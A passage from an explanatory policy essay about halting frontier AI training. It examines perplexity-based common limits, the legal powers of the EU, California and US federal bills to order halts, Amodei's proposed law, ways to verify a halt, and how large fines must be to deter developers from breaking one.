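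Comparing companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models read the same 6,000 characters and predict them equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,200 for each. If the first model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes 1,500 tokens and the second's makes 2,000, their scores are 0.80 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model's developer but not the first's.

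In this example, the companies could fix the problem by dividing by the number of characters, which gives both models 0.20. Three OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed the adjustment but objected that a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

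Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. He also objected that researchers could keep discovering better training methods during a pause, and that a thief who stole them all would probably end the pause abruptly. He prefers caps on computing power. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be inadequate. Pachocki himself raised another difficulty, according to Mint's *Explained*. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows how low a score can go. As models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in it will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so the companies would have to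 set successive limits closer and closer together.

The proposal also has no usable condition for resuming development yet. Pachocki gave one example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Companies worried about theft could use a confirmed security level as the milestone instead.

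A common limit would also disadvantage the leader more than its followers. If Lowfield reached the limit three months before Highmoor, it would have to wait there while Highmoor caught up. Highmoor could overtake Lowfield if Lowfield alone halted for a long time, but not under a common limit. Some developers might accept the risk of losing their lead if they could not fall behind.

### Who can order a halt today

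The European Commission has broad power over the sale of AI models but not over their training. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company in California could take its model off the European market and carry on training the next one.

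California's SB 53 lets the state fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but gives no official the power to order a halt. A developer's promise to halt may not appear in the document that the state enforces. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

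In June, the US government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that it could take a model out of use without a new AI law. But it did not require Anthropic to stop training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, adds promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord would have companies "self-police". It is voluntary, so a company could leave without breaking any law.

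The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would go further. It would make large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering, among other things, the protection of unreleased weights. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check its compliance every year. For the largest developers, organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. This would fill a gap left by reviews that check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

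If Lowfield's framework contained a halt clause, the bill would make following it a federal duty. But Lowfield could delete the clause the day before a halt was due, because the bill gives a developer up to 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. Regulators could prevent this by making a halt clause one of the minimum requirements they must set under the bill. The bill's own list of what a framework must cover includes decisions about releasing a model and using it internally, but does not mention a decision to stop training.

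The bill also defines acceptable protection by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a very useful model should be allowed to proceed with weaker security than a less useful one. A halt-and-resume rule requires the same security level for both.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants Congress to go further. In a November essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

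Apart from the waiting period, Amodei proposes four requirements. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and Common Dreams adds that the government could block those it found unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. The last, which he calls "pacing the frontier", is the block on training or releasing models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities.

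This last requirement is the part of his proposal closest to a halt-and-resume rule. It would apply to every American developer, so Lowfield would no longer have to stop while Highmoor carried on under a weaker policy. Its effect would depend on who decides whether security has kept pace with a model's abilities. If the developer decides, the law would add little to a voluntary policy. A regulator would need a scale such as RAND's and a reviewer capable of applying it.

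The law would not bind foreign rivals. Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, including blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and ending remote access from China to data centres. According to InfoCom, he argues that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to develop their models more carefully. Trump has instead used the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. A lead of six to twelve months is already long enough for halts of a few weeks, but not for the years that a developer starting from ordinary security would need to reach SL5.

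According to Lotz, Amodei also argues that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to pass stricter laws. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. A developer with a signed security review could therefore still face a lawsuit if a thief took a model it had failed to guard with reasonable care, which would give it a reason to want an accurate review.

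thezvi supports most of these ideas but doubts that they would have enough force. He thinks that xAI or Meta could easily meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do so too if they chose. The same weakness would affect a law on halts if a company could satisfy it with a well-written document.

### Checking that a halt is real

People outside a company have little way to tell whether it has halted development. They can see whether its products are still available and read its announcements, but a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a model. The law can punish a developer for breaking a halt only if someone can find out that it did.

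A reviewer inside the company can compare scheduling records, electricity use and model fingerprints, as a partial halt requires. But those checks cover only the machines the reviewer knows about, so Lowfield could rent chips from a cloud provider and train there while its own data centre stood idle. To detect this, the reviewer would need a list of all the computing the company uses, checked against its spending and the cloud providers' records.

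Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice a secret training run, because dozens of engineers would have to work on it. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A developer might reasonably hide the design of a new training method from outsiders, but if it hides the existence of a run, evaluators can't verify the halt. An evaluator could settle for knowing how many chips each job used and which model it changed, without learning the method.

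Random inspections would catch some violations at lower cost. Suppose Lowfield secretly trains on 7 days of a 28-day halt, and an inspector checks four times, each on a day chosen at random. If the inspector always recognises forbidden training, the chance of catching Lowfield is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. If Lowfield can disguise the work half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41 per cent. Continuous records from the chips would be more likely to expose the training, if Lowfield could not alter them.

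Inspections cannot stop researchers from planning during a halt. Lowfield's researchers could design a better training run on paper and start it the day the halt ends. A rule against this would have to stop them from working, and the company may need the same researchers to repair its security. It is more practical to define the halt by what the company's computers do and accept that some research will continue.

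### Making a breach cost more than a halt

A developer that cares only about money will keep the rule if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what it would save by continuing development. At the $50 million a week used earlier, a 24-day halt costs Lowfield about $171 million. The penalty therefore has to exceed about $250 million if inspectors have a 68 per cent chance of catching a breach, or about $415 million if they have a 41 per cent chance.

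On these figures, California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than the cost of three and a half hours of the halt. The EU's maximum, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $600 million for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. That would be enough to deter the company from breaking a 24-day halt but not a year-long one, which would cost $2.6 billion. A fixed maximum therefore deters developers from breaking short halts but not long ones, which they are most tempted to break. A fine for each day of forbidden work would grow with that temptation. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the fine would have to exceed $14 million a day to deter developers.

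Voluntary policies rely mainly on a different penalty, embarrassment, which does not depend on courts. Karnofsky wrote that they were meant to work because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had publicly set for itself. This pressure apparently helped push Anthropic towards ASL-3. But the embarrassment does not grow in proportion to the length of the halt, and a company can reduce it by changing the policy openly and giving reasons.

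A regulator could also take away what a developer gained by breaking the rule. If a company trained a model during a halt, the law could forbid the company to use or sell it and require it to delete the weights. The company would have paid for the training and received no product, though its researchers would still remember what they had learned. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate how much the model would have earned.

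A fine of any size may fail to deter some developers. If Lowfield's managers believe that the next model will decide which company dominates the industry, they may pay $600 million and consider it cheap. The regulator would then need the power to stop the work, for example by ordering cloud providers to cut off Lowfield's computing until the reviewer had signed.
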